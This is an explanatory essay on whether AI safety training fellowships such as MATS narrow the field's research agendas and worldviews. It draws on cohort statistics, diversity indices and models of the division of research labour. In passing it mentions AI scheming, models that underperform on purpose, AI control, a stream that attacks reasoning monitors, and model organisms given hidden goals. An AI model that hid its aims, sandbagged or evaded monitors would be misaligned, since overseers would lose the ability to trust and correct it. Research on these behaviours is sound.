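# Do AI safety training programs narrow the field's research agendas and worldviews?

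## How AI safety training programs work and what they are accused of

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People in the field worry that criminals and states could misuse powerful systems, and that systems could act against their developers' intentions. Most newcomers now enter through a mentored fellowship, a program of a few months in which they work with an established researcher and are expected to produce a piece of research. A fellowship is something between a summer internship and the start of a doctorate.

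MATS is the best documented program and the largest full-time one. It started in 2021 and has offices in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 run was its biggest to date, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS, which counted 631 alumni by August 2026. When a few organisations train that many of a small field's recruits, the way they steer people affects what the field works on, and critics object to this steering.

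### From a mentor's proposal to a job

At MATS, an established researcher or a team at an organisation offers to supervise fellows on a set of related projects. MATS selects among these offers, and each one it accepts becomes a stream that fellows apply to. Some streams come from companies that build leading AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others come from nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems in check, or the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley group that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. MATS groups its streams into seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building. It added the last two in autumn 2026.

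Applicants then go through several rounds. For the cohort that starts on 19 January 2027, they had until 6 September 2026 to send MATS a general application, which included their background, short written answers, the names of two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. They could apply to as many tracks as they liked. Applicants to the Empirical track who pass this round take one or two standard assessments of technical skill and research taste, meaning the ability to tell a promising question from a poor one. The coding test alone takes three to five hours. Those who pass then choose and rank streams. Applicants to the other six tracks do this directly after passing the first round. In October and early November, mentors read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or set further tests, and rank the ones they want. A matching process combines the two sets of rankings,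 and offers go out by mid-November.

MATS does not require earlier experience in AI safety, so for some fellows, the first research agenda they work on seriously is that of the stream that accepts them. A research agenda is a line of research with its own problem, methods and account of how it would reduce risk from AI.

Fellows' say over their research question varies widely between streams. In one MATS stream, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and fellows decide how to pursue it. Mentors also set the direction in a stream that studies scheming, which is when an AI system hides aims that conflict with its developers' aims. One biosecurity mentor lets fellows scope their own project if the mentor agrees that it is useful and viable. In a common arrangement, the mentor offers a short list of projects, and the fellow picks one or pitches something else.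 The stream that Anthropic coordinates has the most elaborate procedure. Researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some of them before stating their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, with the person who pitched it as main mentor.

The project then runs for 10 to 12 weeks, normally at 40 hours a week. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles. The program runs workshops on research methods and seminars on technical safety and governance. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS pays a stipend of $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and gives fellows in technical streams up to $16,000 a month for computing.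 It strongly encourages fellows to attend in person because it considers daily contact with the cohort and others in the field a core part of the experience.

Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which begins about two weeks after the main program ends. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80 percent of those who applied for one. Someone who applied to the program in September 2026, started in January 2027 and took the longest extension could still be working with the same mentor in April 2028, about nineteen months after first applying.

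Participants often find jobs through the same connections. People from the Anthropic stream often move on to Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. MATS reports that 75 percent of all its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend), transparency or security. The figure combines all kinds of safety work, so it doesn't show how many alumni work on each research agenda.

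### Other programs

Several other fellowships follow the same pattern but differ in length, location and the kind of people they recruit. Where the organisers publish a size, the latest figure is given here.

- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time online program of three months. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026; Kairos, the organisation that runs it, gave 309 participants on 80 projects for autumn 2025.
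- ERA runs for ten weeks in Cambridge, England, and ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people: seven in technical safety, eight in technical governance and nine in governance.
- LASR Labs puts participants into teams of three or four, who spend 13 weeks in London writing a paper under a supervisor.
- The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Anthropic launched it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025.
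- The PIBBSS Fellowship, run by an organisation now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS itself), recruits mostly doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and evolutionary biology; PIBBSS expects about 20 in the cohort that starts in Cape Town in November 2026.
- Pivotal brings about 25 fellows to London for nine weeks.

These programs overlap more than the list suggests. Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, have both supplied mentors to MATS, SPAR, ERA and LASR Labs. Pivotal and LASR Labs share a building in London. Some people attend more than one program, and a technical fellow in ERA's summer 2026 cohort had already completed LASR Labs and MATS.

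In the Anthropic program, unlike the others, one company provides the mentors, sets the research priorities and hires many of the graduates. Over 35 percent of its past fellows joined Anthropic full time.

### The main research agendas

Six research agendas make up much of what the programs offer. In the table, a "model" is a trained AI system, usually one that produces text.

| Agenda | What researchers do | An example from a program |
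|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | They try to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. | Anthropic fellows released a tool that partly traces the internal steps behind a given output. |
| Evaluations | They test what models can do or tend to do, especially where this bears on danger. | An ERA fellow worked on automated ways to catch models that underperform on purpose. |
| Scalable oversight | They look for ways in which people can supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful to check directly. | The Anthropic stream at MATS has it among its areas. |
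| AI control | They design safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against its operators. | A MATS stream attacks and tests the monitors that read a model's written-out reasoning. |
| Agent foundations | They use mathematics and philosophy to work out what an agent is and what it would take to align one. | A MATS stream asks when humans can justifiably trust an AI system. |
| Governance | They study the laws, institutions and company rules that could keep AI development safe. | An ERA fellow designed a system for reporting AI incidents in British public services. |

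The boundaries between these agendas are loose. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability stream at MATS, tells applicants that a project may involve studying a model's internals or simply reading the reasoning it writes out, whichever suits the problem. Some work, such as research on "model organisms", belongs to several agendas at once. Model organisms are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, such as a hidden goal, to study how the flaw arises and whether their methods detect it.

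The agendas also call for different skills. Applicants to the control stream should have solid programming skills and, ideally, some knowledge of the control literature. The mentor of the agent foundations stream describes a candidate's fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so a serious lack of one is hard to make up for with the other.

### The two charges

Critics accuse these programs of crowding newcomers into a few fashionable agendas and of passing on one community's assumptions. Either charge could be true without the other. For example, a program might spread its fellows evenly over twenty agendas and still leave them all with the same beliefs about the future.

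The argument that the programs narrow research agendas starts with which projects are available. Newcomers can choose only among the streams on offer, and established researchers offer streams on what they already work on. Critics say popular agendas then attract still more people. Nanda alone has supervised about 60 MATS fellows. Applicants also cluster: according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, the most popular project of autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, in a round with 309 places across 80 projects. A fellow who does well gets a paper, perhaps a year's extension with the same mentor, and then perhaps a job with that mentor's colleagues. A few years later the former fellow is supervising newcomers, most likely on the same agenda. An agenda with no mentors gets no fellows, so it produces no future mentors.

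All of this could happen even with good management and good agendas. In its strongest form, the charge is that the programs train the field's recruits in a few lines of research before anyone knows which lines will do most to reduce the danger. If those lines fail, few people will have the skills to take up the alternatives. Organisers have some sympathy with this worry. PIBBSS set out to bring unusual directions into the field, yet its *Retrospective* on its 2024 fellowship includes plans for a better balance of research directions. The main reply is that programs reflect the field, since their streams follow the interests of working researchers and the jobs available, and that fellows move on when an agenda disappoints.

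The charge about assumptions concerns fellows' worldviews, meaning their linked beliefs about how AI will develop, what the main dangers are and what should be done. Critics think the organisations that supply most of the mentors share a standard set of these beliefs: very powerful AI may arrive within years, the gravest danger is that humans lose control of it, and technical research in or near the leading companies is a good way to reduce that danger. Some programs include some of these beliefs in their terms. LASR Labs, for example, requires every project to aim at reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

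Critics argue that fellows spend about three months hearing these beliefs from their supervisor, seminar speakers and the people they share an office and meals with. At that stage they know too little to argue back, and their next job may depend on the same people's good opinion. Many will end up deferring, meaning they hold a view because someone they trust holds it, without having judged the reasons. Several hundred researchers who agree about the dangers of AI also appear to have reached that view separately. If most of them took it from the same few dozen mentors, outsiders and funders will give their agreement far more weight than it deserves.

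People trained in other fields may also struggle to get their ideas considered. In an account of its 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS argued that interdisciplinary research would probably be neglected without special effort, because specialists in different fields must explain so much background before they can understand one another. Critics say a program would make this worse if it favoured applicants who already share the community's vocabulary. Defenders answer that ten or twelve weeks of project work, with perhaps an hour of supervision a week, are too little to impose a worldview, and that many fellows held the community's beliefs before they applied.

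## What narrowing means and how to measure it

People who call training programs narrow may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A program that covers few research agendas can still make the field more varied. If a fellowship teaches ten people a year only agent foundations, and nobody else trains people for this work, it sustains an agenda that might otherwise die out. Anyone can check the simplest complaint, that a program covers few agendas, by reading its list of streams, but this is a poor way to tell whether the program narrows the field.

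Another complaint is that a program selects narrowly, so the people it admits are spread over fewer agendas than its applicants. Comparing the two groups should reveal this, but the most important narrowing can happen earlier, when people decide whether to apply. Suppose a hundred newcomers want to work on ten topics, and those interested in five of the topics never apply because last year's streams didn't cover them. If the program then admits people in exact proportion to the applications for each topic, the comparison will show no narrowing, even though half of the topics have disappeared.

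Critics who worry about AI safety as a whole mean that the field is less varied than it would have been without the program, which is harder to establish. A program with five equal tracks can narrow the field in this sense if it recruits philosophers, biologists and economists who would each have brought an unusual approach to AI safety on their own, and gives them all projects in the five standard areas. Its own statistics would still show an even spread of fellows across the tracks. Conversely, a program can put everyone on interpretability without drawing anyone away from other agendas, if its fellows would otherwise have taken ordinary software jobs. Interpretability's share of the field goes up, but the number of people working on everything else stays the same. Critics and defenders could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the field had narrowed, because the critics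 are thinking of shares and the defenders of headcounts.

Finally, people on different agendas may share the same assumptions. One fellow might draft rules for reporting AI incidents, and another might build software that monitors models' written reasoning. They would be far apart on a chart of research topics, but if both chose their projects because they expect something like today's language models to match human researchers within five years, both projects lose much of their value if that forecast is wrong. Two fellows on the same agenda can share fewer assumptions. One may work on AI control because she expects models to scheme against their operators, while her colleague doubts that they will and wants inexpensive safeguards against ordinary malfunctions.

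### The effective number of tracks

The diversity of a group of researchers depends on more than the number of topics they cover. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, separate three aspects of diversity. Variety is the number of categories with anyone in them. Balance is how evenly people are spread across the categories. Disparity is how much the categories differ from one another.

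A plain count of tracks captures only variety. A program with 96 fellows on interpretability and one on each of four other topics has five tracks, and so does a program with 20 fellows on each. The effective number of tracks corrects for this by taking balance into account:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

Here p₁ is the share of people in the first track, p₂ the share in the second, and so on through all k tracks. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two people picked at random work in the same track, if the same person can be picked twice. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure market concentration. For five equal tracks, the sum is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, so N is 5. For the program with 96 fellows on one topic, N is about 1.1.

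For its Winter 2024-25 cohort, MATS published the figures needed for this calculation. They cover the researchers who applied to be mentors, the mentors MATS accepted, and the fellows who worked under them. The MATS agency track includes research on agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems, and how a system could learn human values.

| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
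|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) |
| Governance | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 77 |
| Effective number of tracks | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 |

It is easiest to square the total and divide by the sum of the squared counts, which gives the same result as the formula. For the applicants, the squared counts are 324, 196, 576, 225 and 225, which add up to 1,546. The square of 86 is 7,396, and 7,396 divided by 1,546 is 4.8. (MATS received 87 applications, but its track counts add up to 86.)

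The highest possible value with five tracks is 5, so all three groups were spread quite evenly. The fellows were slightly more concentrated than the researchers who had offered to mentor them, but the gap is small. If four of the 24 fellows in oversight and control had worked on governance instead, the figure for fellows would have been 4.7, the same as for mentors.

Most of the drop in the effective number came after MATS had chosen its mentors. Interpretability mentors took on an average of 2.6 fellows each, and governance mentors 1.3. The choice of mentors hardly changed the effective number, though it changed the cohort a good deal. MATS, which accepted some mentors partly to keep its research varied, took 11 of the 18 applicants in oversight and control but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability. Interpretability went from the largest track among applicants to the third largest among mentors.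 The effective number doesn't reflect such changes because it depends only on the sizes of the tracks, not on which track has which size. It would stay the same if the governance and evaluations tracks traded sizes.

The choice of categories matters even more. MATS defined them itself and warned that they are coarse and may not represent each mentor's research well. It put scalable oversight and AI control in one track, although they are usually considered separate agendas, with different methods and different assumptions about how far to trust a model. MATS did not publish how the people in this track divided between the two. If they split evenly at every stage and the two agendas are counted as separate tracks, the effective numbers become 5.3 for applicants, 5.9 for mentors and 5.6 for fellows. The narrowing from applicants to fellows then becomes a slight widening.

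Coarse tracks can also hide narrowing. The effective number of tracks among fellows would be 4.4 whether the 18 interpretability fellows worked on 18 different methods or all on the same one. Suppose the applicants in every track were evenly divided among three agendas, and all the fellows in a track worked on just one of them. The effective number of agendas would fall from 14.4 among applicants to 4.4 among fellows, while the effective number of tracks would fall only from 4.8 to 4.4.

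The counts also leave out people who never applied. They cover established researchers who applied to be mentors, whereas the criticism is mostly about newcomers. MATS did not give a similar breakdown of fellowship applicants, so the figures cannot show whether it rejected newcomers with unusual interests at a higher rate.

### Counting the whole field

To compare a program with the field, one needs to know how the field's staff are spread across areas of work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety, with a category and an estimate of full-time staff for each. It estimates that about 600 people work in technical research and about 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

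Adding up the technical organisations active in 2025 by category gives 604 people:

| Category | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of large language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
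| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Eight smaller categories | 30 | 5% |

The 17 categories have an effective number of 5.3. The imaginary fellowship in agent foundations has an effective number of 1, the lowest possible. If all ten of its graduates joined the field, agent foundations would grow from 8 people to 18, and the whole field's effective number would rise to 5.4.

The MATS cohort can also be compared with the field, although the categories match only roughly. Leaving governance aside, 10 of the 69 technical fellows, or 14 percent, were in the agency track. The nearest categories in the field count are agent foundations, value learning and multi-agent alignment, which together have 22 people, or under 4 percent. On this comparison, MATS gave a larger share of its places to this kind of work than the field did. That fits poorly with both the criticism that the program simply crowds people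 into the popular agendas and the defense that programs merely mirror the field.

The comparison is weak evidence for either side, because the field count is rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organisation a single category, so it counts all 40 people it attributes to Anthropic as interpretability researchers. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, only one of which is the interpretability team. Moving those 40 people to the miscellaneous category would lower the field's effective number from 5.3 to 4.7, which is more than the difference between applicants and fellows at MATS.

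Readers also objected that the analysis leaves out many people. It covers staff at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many Chinese groups and academics who do similar work under other names. One commenter, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, estimated that the centre had 18 technical staff, while the analysis listed 10. The author agreed that the count was a proxy for the size of the field.

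Arb Research took a different approach and started from research agendas, of which it distinguished about 70. For many of them it estimated the number of full-time researchers, usually as a broad range:

- 100 to 200 for reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model;
- 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity down into simpler features;
- more than 100 for safeguards that block harmful behaviour while a model is in use;
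- 5 to 50 for AI control;
- more than 500, "in some sense", for iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by repeatedly training it on feedback about its output.

The range for control easily includes the 11 people in the other count. The figure for iterative alignment is much harder to reconcile, because it almost equals the other count's total for all technical research. Arb Research included the teams that do iterative alignment at most of the large AI companies, while the other count has only 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Adding 500 people to the other count as an extra category would lower the field's effective number to about 3.8, though some people would be counted twice. So whether the field looks concentrated depends heavily on whether you count the people who make commercial models behave well as safety researchers.

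Arb Research's estimates cannot be converted directly into shares of the field either. Its *Methodology* explains that people and work can appear under several agendas, and that an agenda may be held together by similar methods, similar aims, or just the same leaders and collaborators. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. They acknowledge that they mostly captured work that could already be written up as a paper, so early and unusual research, which matters most to critics of narrowing, is most likely to be missing.

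### Measuring diversity from papers

Researchers can derive categories from what people write instead of assigning people to categories by hand. To do this for AI research in general, Klinger and colleagues downloaded 1.84 million articles from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers before peer review, and identified those about AI by their subject labels and vocabulary. A program then grouped words that tend to occur in the same abstracts into 750 topics, and the researchers discarded 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret. Each paper was represented as a mix of topics, and adding up the mixes for each year gave the make-up of the whole field.

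They measured diversity in three ways. One was balance, or how evenly research is spread across topics, which they calculated from both the Herfindahl index and entropy. Another was the Rao-Stirling index, which also accounts for disparity, or how different the topics are. For every pair of topics, it multiplies the two shares by the distance between the topics, then adds up the results. Topics that rarely appear in the same paper are far apart. For example, two programs might each have two equal tracks. In one, the tracks are variants of the same interpretability technique, at a distance of 0.1. In the other, they are interpretability and governance, at a distance of 0.9. Both programs are equally balanced, with an effective number of 2 tracks, but the second scores nine times as high on the Rao-Stirling index.

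The third measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many people work on each. A field in which nearly everyone studies one topic can score well if a few people work on a wide range of others. This measure suits someone who worries that a field will lose the ability to change course, but balance is better for someone who worries about where most of the effort goes.

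Klinger and colleagues found that balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017, while Weitzman diversity grew earlier and more smoothly. The broad pattern of growth followed by stagnation, and sometimes decline, held when they repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI papers, with another method of finding topics, and with the same number of papers from each year. These measures are based on shares, and the total number of AI papers was growing very fast, so the number of papers on nearly every topic could have increased while diversity stagnated.

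They also drew repeated samples of 1,000 papers that involved companies and 1,000 that didn't, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. The evidence was weaker when they looked at 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each one published. Companies had lower balance and lower Rao-Stirling diversity in all twelve versions of this analysis, but the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain in only three. They also remark that each organisation can become more varied while the field does not, if they all branch out into the same topics. Similarly, ten fellowships that offered the same five tracks would each look diverse, but together they would cover only those five.

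The study doesn't settle anything about AI safety, since it covers AI as a whole and its data stop in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is more relevant. It uses similar methods to find the main themes in 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,770 on AI ethics. The ethics papers deal mostly with injustice and harms that AI already causes, and the safety papers mostly with anticipating risks from what AI systems may become able to do. The two overlap on transparency, reproducible research and weak governance. This points to a kind of narrowness that a count limited to AI safety can't detect. A fellowship could divide its places evenly among every agenda in the table above and still have nobody working on discrimination by hiring software, for example.

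Papers are an imperfect guide to what people work on. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered much of their material from 35 organisations they chose and from individual researchers. They excluded blog posts because these usually lack the data the method needs, but new safety research often appears there first. An analysis of fellows' papers would have the same problem, and would probably undercount policy and theoretical work whose authors publish mostly in other forms.

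### The missing comparisons

The available counts describe how people were divided at one time. To show that a program has narrowed the field, we would also need to know what its fellows would have done without it, and no published study seems to have tested this directly. One test would be to compare applicants whom a program barely admitted with those it barely rejected. The two groups should start out similar, so if the admitted group were much more concentrated on a few agendas three years later, the program would be the likely cause. A program with several thousand applicants already has most of the necessary records, but it would still have to find out what the rejected applicants went on to do.

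Even a simple trend over time is hard to measure. Arb Research has published its review every year since 2023, but between 2024 and 2025 it changed the top level of its classification from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" methods, which work with a model's behaviour, and "white-box" methods, which look inside the model. Its *Methodology* describes the classification as specific to the year. Measuring a trend would require sorting the older work again under one fixed set of agendas.

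Counting how many people work on each agenda doesn't show whether they share assumptions. To find out, researchers would have to ask fellows on different agendas the same questions before and after a program, such as when they expect very powerful AI and what they think the greatest danger is. They would also have to ask rejected applicants, because everyone's views on AI may shift over the same three months.

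## When concentration is a mistake

If one research agenda is far more promising than the rest, most of a field's researchers should probably work on it. Philosophers of science have long asked how many should work on something else, and several have built mathematical models to answer the question.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) discusses chemistry in the late eighteenth century, when Lavoisier's new theory was replacing the phlogiston theory of burning. He asks readers to imagine that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 one morning, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all change sides as soon as they heard, and nobody would be left working on a theory that was almost as likely to be true. Although each chemist would have acted reasonably, the profession would have divided its work badly.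 A community may therefore need some members to pursue an idea they think is less likely to work.

Kitcher then considers a simpler choice, between two methods of solving the same problem. Each method has a return function, which gives its chance of success for any number of people working on it. In the basic version, the first few people raise that chance a lot, later ones raise it less and less, and it levels off at a ceiling.

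### Dividing a hundred researchers

The following example is invented, but its curves have the same form as Kitcher's. A field has 100 researchers and two agendas, A and B. Success in either agenda is enough, and the two succeed or fail independently. With a people on agenda A and b people on agenda B, the chances of success are:

- Agenda A: 0.5(1 − e^(−a/20))
- Agenda B: 0.2(1 − e^(−b/20))

The chance of success therefore can't exceed 50 percent for agenda A or 20 percent for agenda B. An agenda reaches 63 percent of its maximum chance with twenty people and 95 percent with sixty. The field fails only if both agendas fail, so its chance of success is one minus the product of their chances of failure.

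| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 49.7% | 0% | 49.7% |
| 90 | 10 | 49.4% | 7.9% | 53.4% |
| 80 | 20 | 49.1% | 12.6% | 55.5% |
| 64 | 36 | 48.0% | 16.7% | 56.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 45.9% | 18.4% | 55.8% |
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 19.9% | 19.9% |

The best split is about 64 people on A and 36 on B. When everyone is on A, the hundredth person there adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person on B would add about half a point. Moving people from A to B raises the chance of success until one more researcher would add the same on either agenda. For these curves, that happens when A has 20 × ln 4, or about 28, more people than B. The 4 is the ratio of the odds of success at the two ceilings, which are 1 to 1 for A and 1 to 4 for B.

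The exact split matters much less than having somebody on B. An 80 to 20 split is only about one point worse than the best one, and the first ten people on B provide more than half of the gain from dividing the field. The effective number of tracks is therefore a limited guide to how well the field is divided. Applied to agendas, it is only 1.5 out of a possible 2 for the 80 to 20 split, even though that split is nearly ideal.

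A field with fewer than 28 researchers should put them all on A. In a larger field, A should have 28 more people than the other agenda, so recruits after the first 28 should be split equally between the two.

Kitcher's own formula gives a slightly different split for these curves, about 59 to 41. To simplify the algebra, he assumed that the two methods could not both succeed. A success on B is then never redundant, so the formula assigns B a few more people. Either way, he found that dividing the workforce helps when there are many workers, when the methods respond quickly to extra effort, and when their prospects are not too far apart.

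### Rewards that spread people out

Nobody assigns researchers to agendas in this way, and if they all simply join the agenda most likely to succeed, they will all end up on A. Kitcher pointed out that ambition might draw some of them to B. If there is a prize for solving the problem, and everyone working on the successful method is equally likely to win it, each researcher's chance of winning falls as their method gets more crowded. In the invented example, prize-seekers would settle at 79 on A and 21 on B, where nobody could improve their chances by switching. The field's chance of success would be 55.7 percent, which is most of what a perfect planner could achieve.

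Under the priority rule, scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, and someone who was a week behind gets little or nothing. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens explained this rule, which seems harsh, as a way of allocating researchers among programs for the benefit of society. He argued that it works especially well where a second success adds little to the first.

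Both accounts assume that researchers know how many people work on each method and how likely each is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and idealization in models of cognitive labor*, weakened such assumptions in simulations and found that the models' results did not hold up, and under some conditions were reversed. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that Strevens assumes published findings can be replicated, even though the priority rule discourages anyone from checking.

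The rule may also be milder in practice than in theory. Stein (2021) used an archive of standardised discoveries to identify races between teams and compare the winners with the losers. The losers were only 2.5 percent less likely to publish, though they were 18 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 20 percent fewer citations. If losing a race does this little harm, researchers have less reason to avoid crowded topics.

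In AI safety, the rewards may even attract people to crowded agendas. Fellows mostly compete for jobs, and agendas with many researchers tend to have many jobs. If jobs grow as fast as the number of people who want them, crowding does not hurt a newcomer's chances of getting one, and the incentive to try something neglected disappears. In *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, Viola (2015) argues more generally that a good division of researchers depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand. Training programs are such institutions.

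In Kitcher's account, a large community can get stuck on a popular method when the alternative needs many people before it achieves much, because a lone researcher gains nothing by switching. He suggested that laboratory directors could solve this problem by moving to the neglected method and taking their students with them. A training program might help in the same way, since a mentor who opens a stream on a neglected agenda brings several people to it at once.

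### Searching for new approaches

These models start with a fixed list of methods whose prospects everyone knows. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead simulates scientists who have to discover which approaches are worth pursuing. It represents a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares, each of which stands for one combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. The height of a square represents the importance of what a scientist would find there. The grid is flat except for two hills.

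In a simulation of scientists exploring a grid with two hills, "followers" preferred neighboring squares that others had already explored, while "mavericks" avoided them. Groups of ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, in 80 steps on average, while groups of ten followers never found both. Four hundred mavericks visited 90 percent of the squares on the hills in 200 steps, while 400 followers visited only 17 percent in 1,000 steps.

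Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the followers' figure to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon thought this was partly because the mavericks helped stuck followers move on. Since avoiding established work is probably expensive, they suggested that the best community would combine many followers with a few mavericks. They also warned that the model was highly idealised. For example, research in the model costs nothing, and a well-explored square never loses its value.

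In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) reported a more basic problem, which was that the original program contained errors. A follower surrounded by worthless squares would step onto a new one, find that the square it had just left was equally good, and step back, repeating this forever. After the researchers corrected the rule, 100 followers visited 23 percent of the squares on the hills by themselves and 21 percent when 50 mavericks were present. The whole gain from adding mavericks therefore came from the mavericks' own exploration.

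*The epistemic division of labor revisited* (Thoma 2015) attributes the original results to implausible modelling choices. It presents a different landscape model in which dividing the work between the two kinds of scientist does help, with one restriction. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduces the original results in another programming language, but reports that small changes to the scientists' rules can have important effects. These models do not establish how many mavericks a field needs.

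Alexander and colleagues also distinguish between diversity in the projects a community works on and diversity in how its members choose projects. A fellowship program might offer a wide range of streams but select only applicants who look for the most established mentor available. Its fellows would be spread over many projects, but few would look for a topic the program didn't offer.

### Keeping alternatives alive long enough

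Even a field that should eventually converge on one agenda can do so too early. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes how the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with simulated scientists who try to find out which of two hypotheses is true, such as whether excess acid or bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Each scientist starts with her own level of confidence, runs experiments, and updates her beliefs on her own results and those of the scientists she is connected to. The results point towards the truth on average, but any single result can be misleading.

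Zollman simulated groups of scientists connected in different ways and ran each arrangement 10,000 times. Scientists arranged in a circle, where each heard only from two neighbours, reached the truth more often than scientists who all heard from one another. But when fully connected groups did reach the truth, they got there faster, about five times as quickly in groups of ten.

When everyone is connected, misleading early results can spread to the whole community at once. Researchers may then all give up on the correct hypothesis, and if nobody tests it any more, no new evidence can correct the mistake. When researchers are connected in a circle, some keep testing it for longer. This diversity is only useful for a time, and the community should converge once it has enough evidence.

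A fellowship cohort that shares an office and attends the same seminars is much closer to the fully connected group. Sharing results this quickly helps fellows avoid dead ends, but a few disappointing papers might also persuade a whole cohort to abandon an agenda. Relying heavily on this comparison would be unwise, though. *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* argues, using Zollman's work as an example, that such simulations need to pass two kinds of robustness test before they can serve as evidence about real science. On this view, treating them only as accounts of how something could happen doesn't help.

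### Whether the example fits AI safety

The invented example depends on assumptions that may not be true of AI safety. Changing them can make concentration look much better or much worse.

Agendas that seem different may fail for the same reason. Suppose that A and B can work only if future AI systems resemble today's language models, that the chance of this is 60 percent, and that the maximum overall chances of success are still 50 percent for A and 20 percent for B. The best split then puts about 73 percent of researchers on A and 27 percent on B. It gives a 51.5 percent chance of success, compared with 49.7 percent for putting everyone on A. Dividing the field adds less than two points, compared with nearly seven when the agendas were independent. Someone who expects future AI to be fundamentally different should therefore care less about how evenly researchers are spread over agendas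 that rely on language models, and more about whether anyone is working on an agenda that doesn't.

Concentration is most harmful when several agendas must succeed together, which may be true of AI safety. For instance, a law that requires companies to test for dangerous capabilities is of little use without reliable tests. If the field in the example needed both A and B to succeed, rather than just one, an even split would be best regardless of their ceilings, with an 8.4 percent chance of success. A 90 to 10 split would have a 3.9 percent chance, and putting everyone on A would have none.

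The first few people to join an agenda may not achieve the most if it needs a minimum number of people to share tools, criticise drafts and train newcomers. Kitcher also considered an S-shaped return function, in which progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of workers. If an agenda needed 40 people to reach its ceiling on that curve, ten people would get only 16 percent of the way there, compared with 39 percent on the curve in the example.

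The difference matters for agendas as small as agent foundations, which had eight people in the 2025 count of the field. If the S-shaped curve is right, adding one fellow a year may achieve little, and the field should either build a proper group or leave the agenda alone. The case for concentrating is even stronger if, as some in the field claim, there are more good ideas than people to work on them.

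**There is enough time.** Suppose the curves in the example describe ten years of work, and that 20 people working for ten years achieve as much as 40 people working for five. If only five years are available, the best split becomes 78 to 22. With less than about 2.8 years, everyone should work on A.

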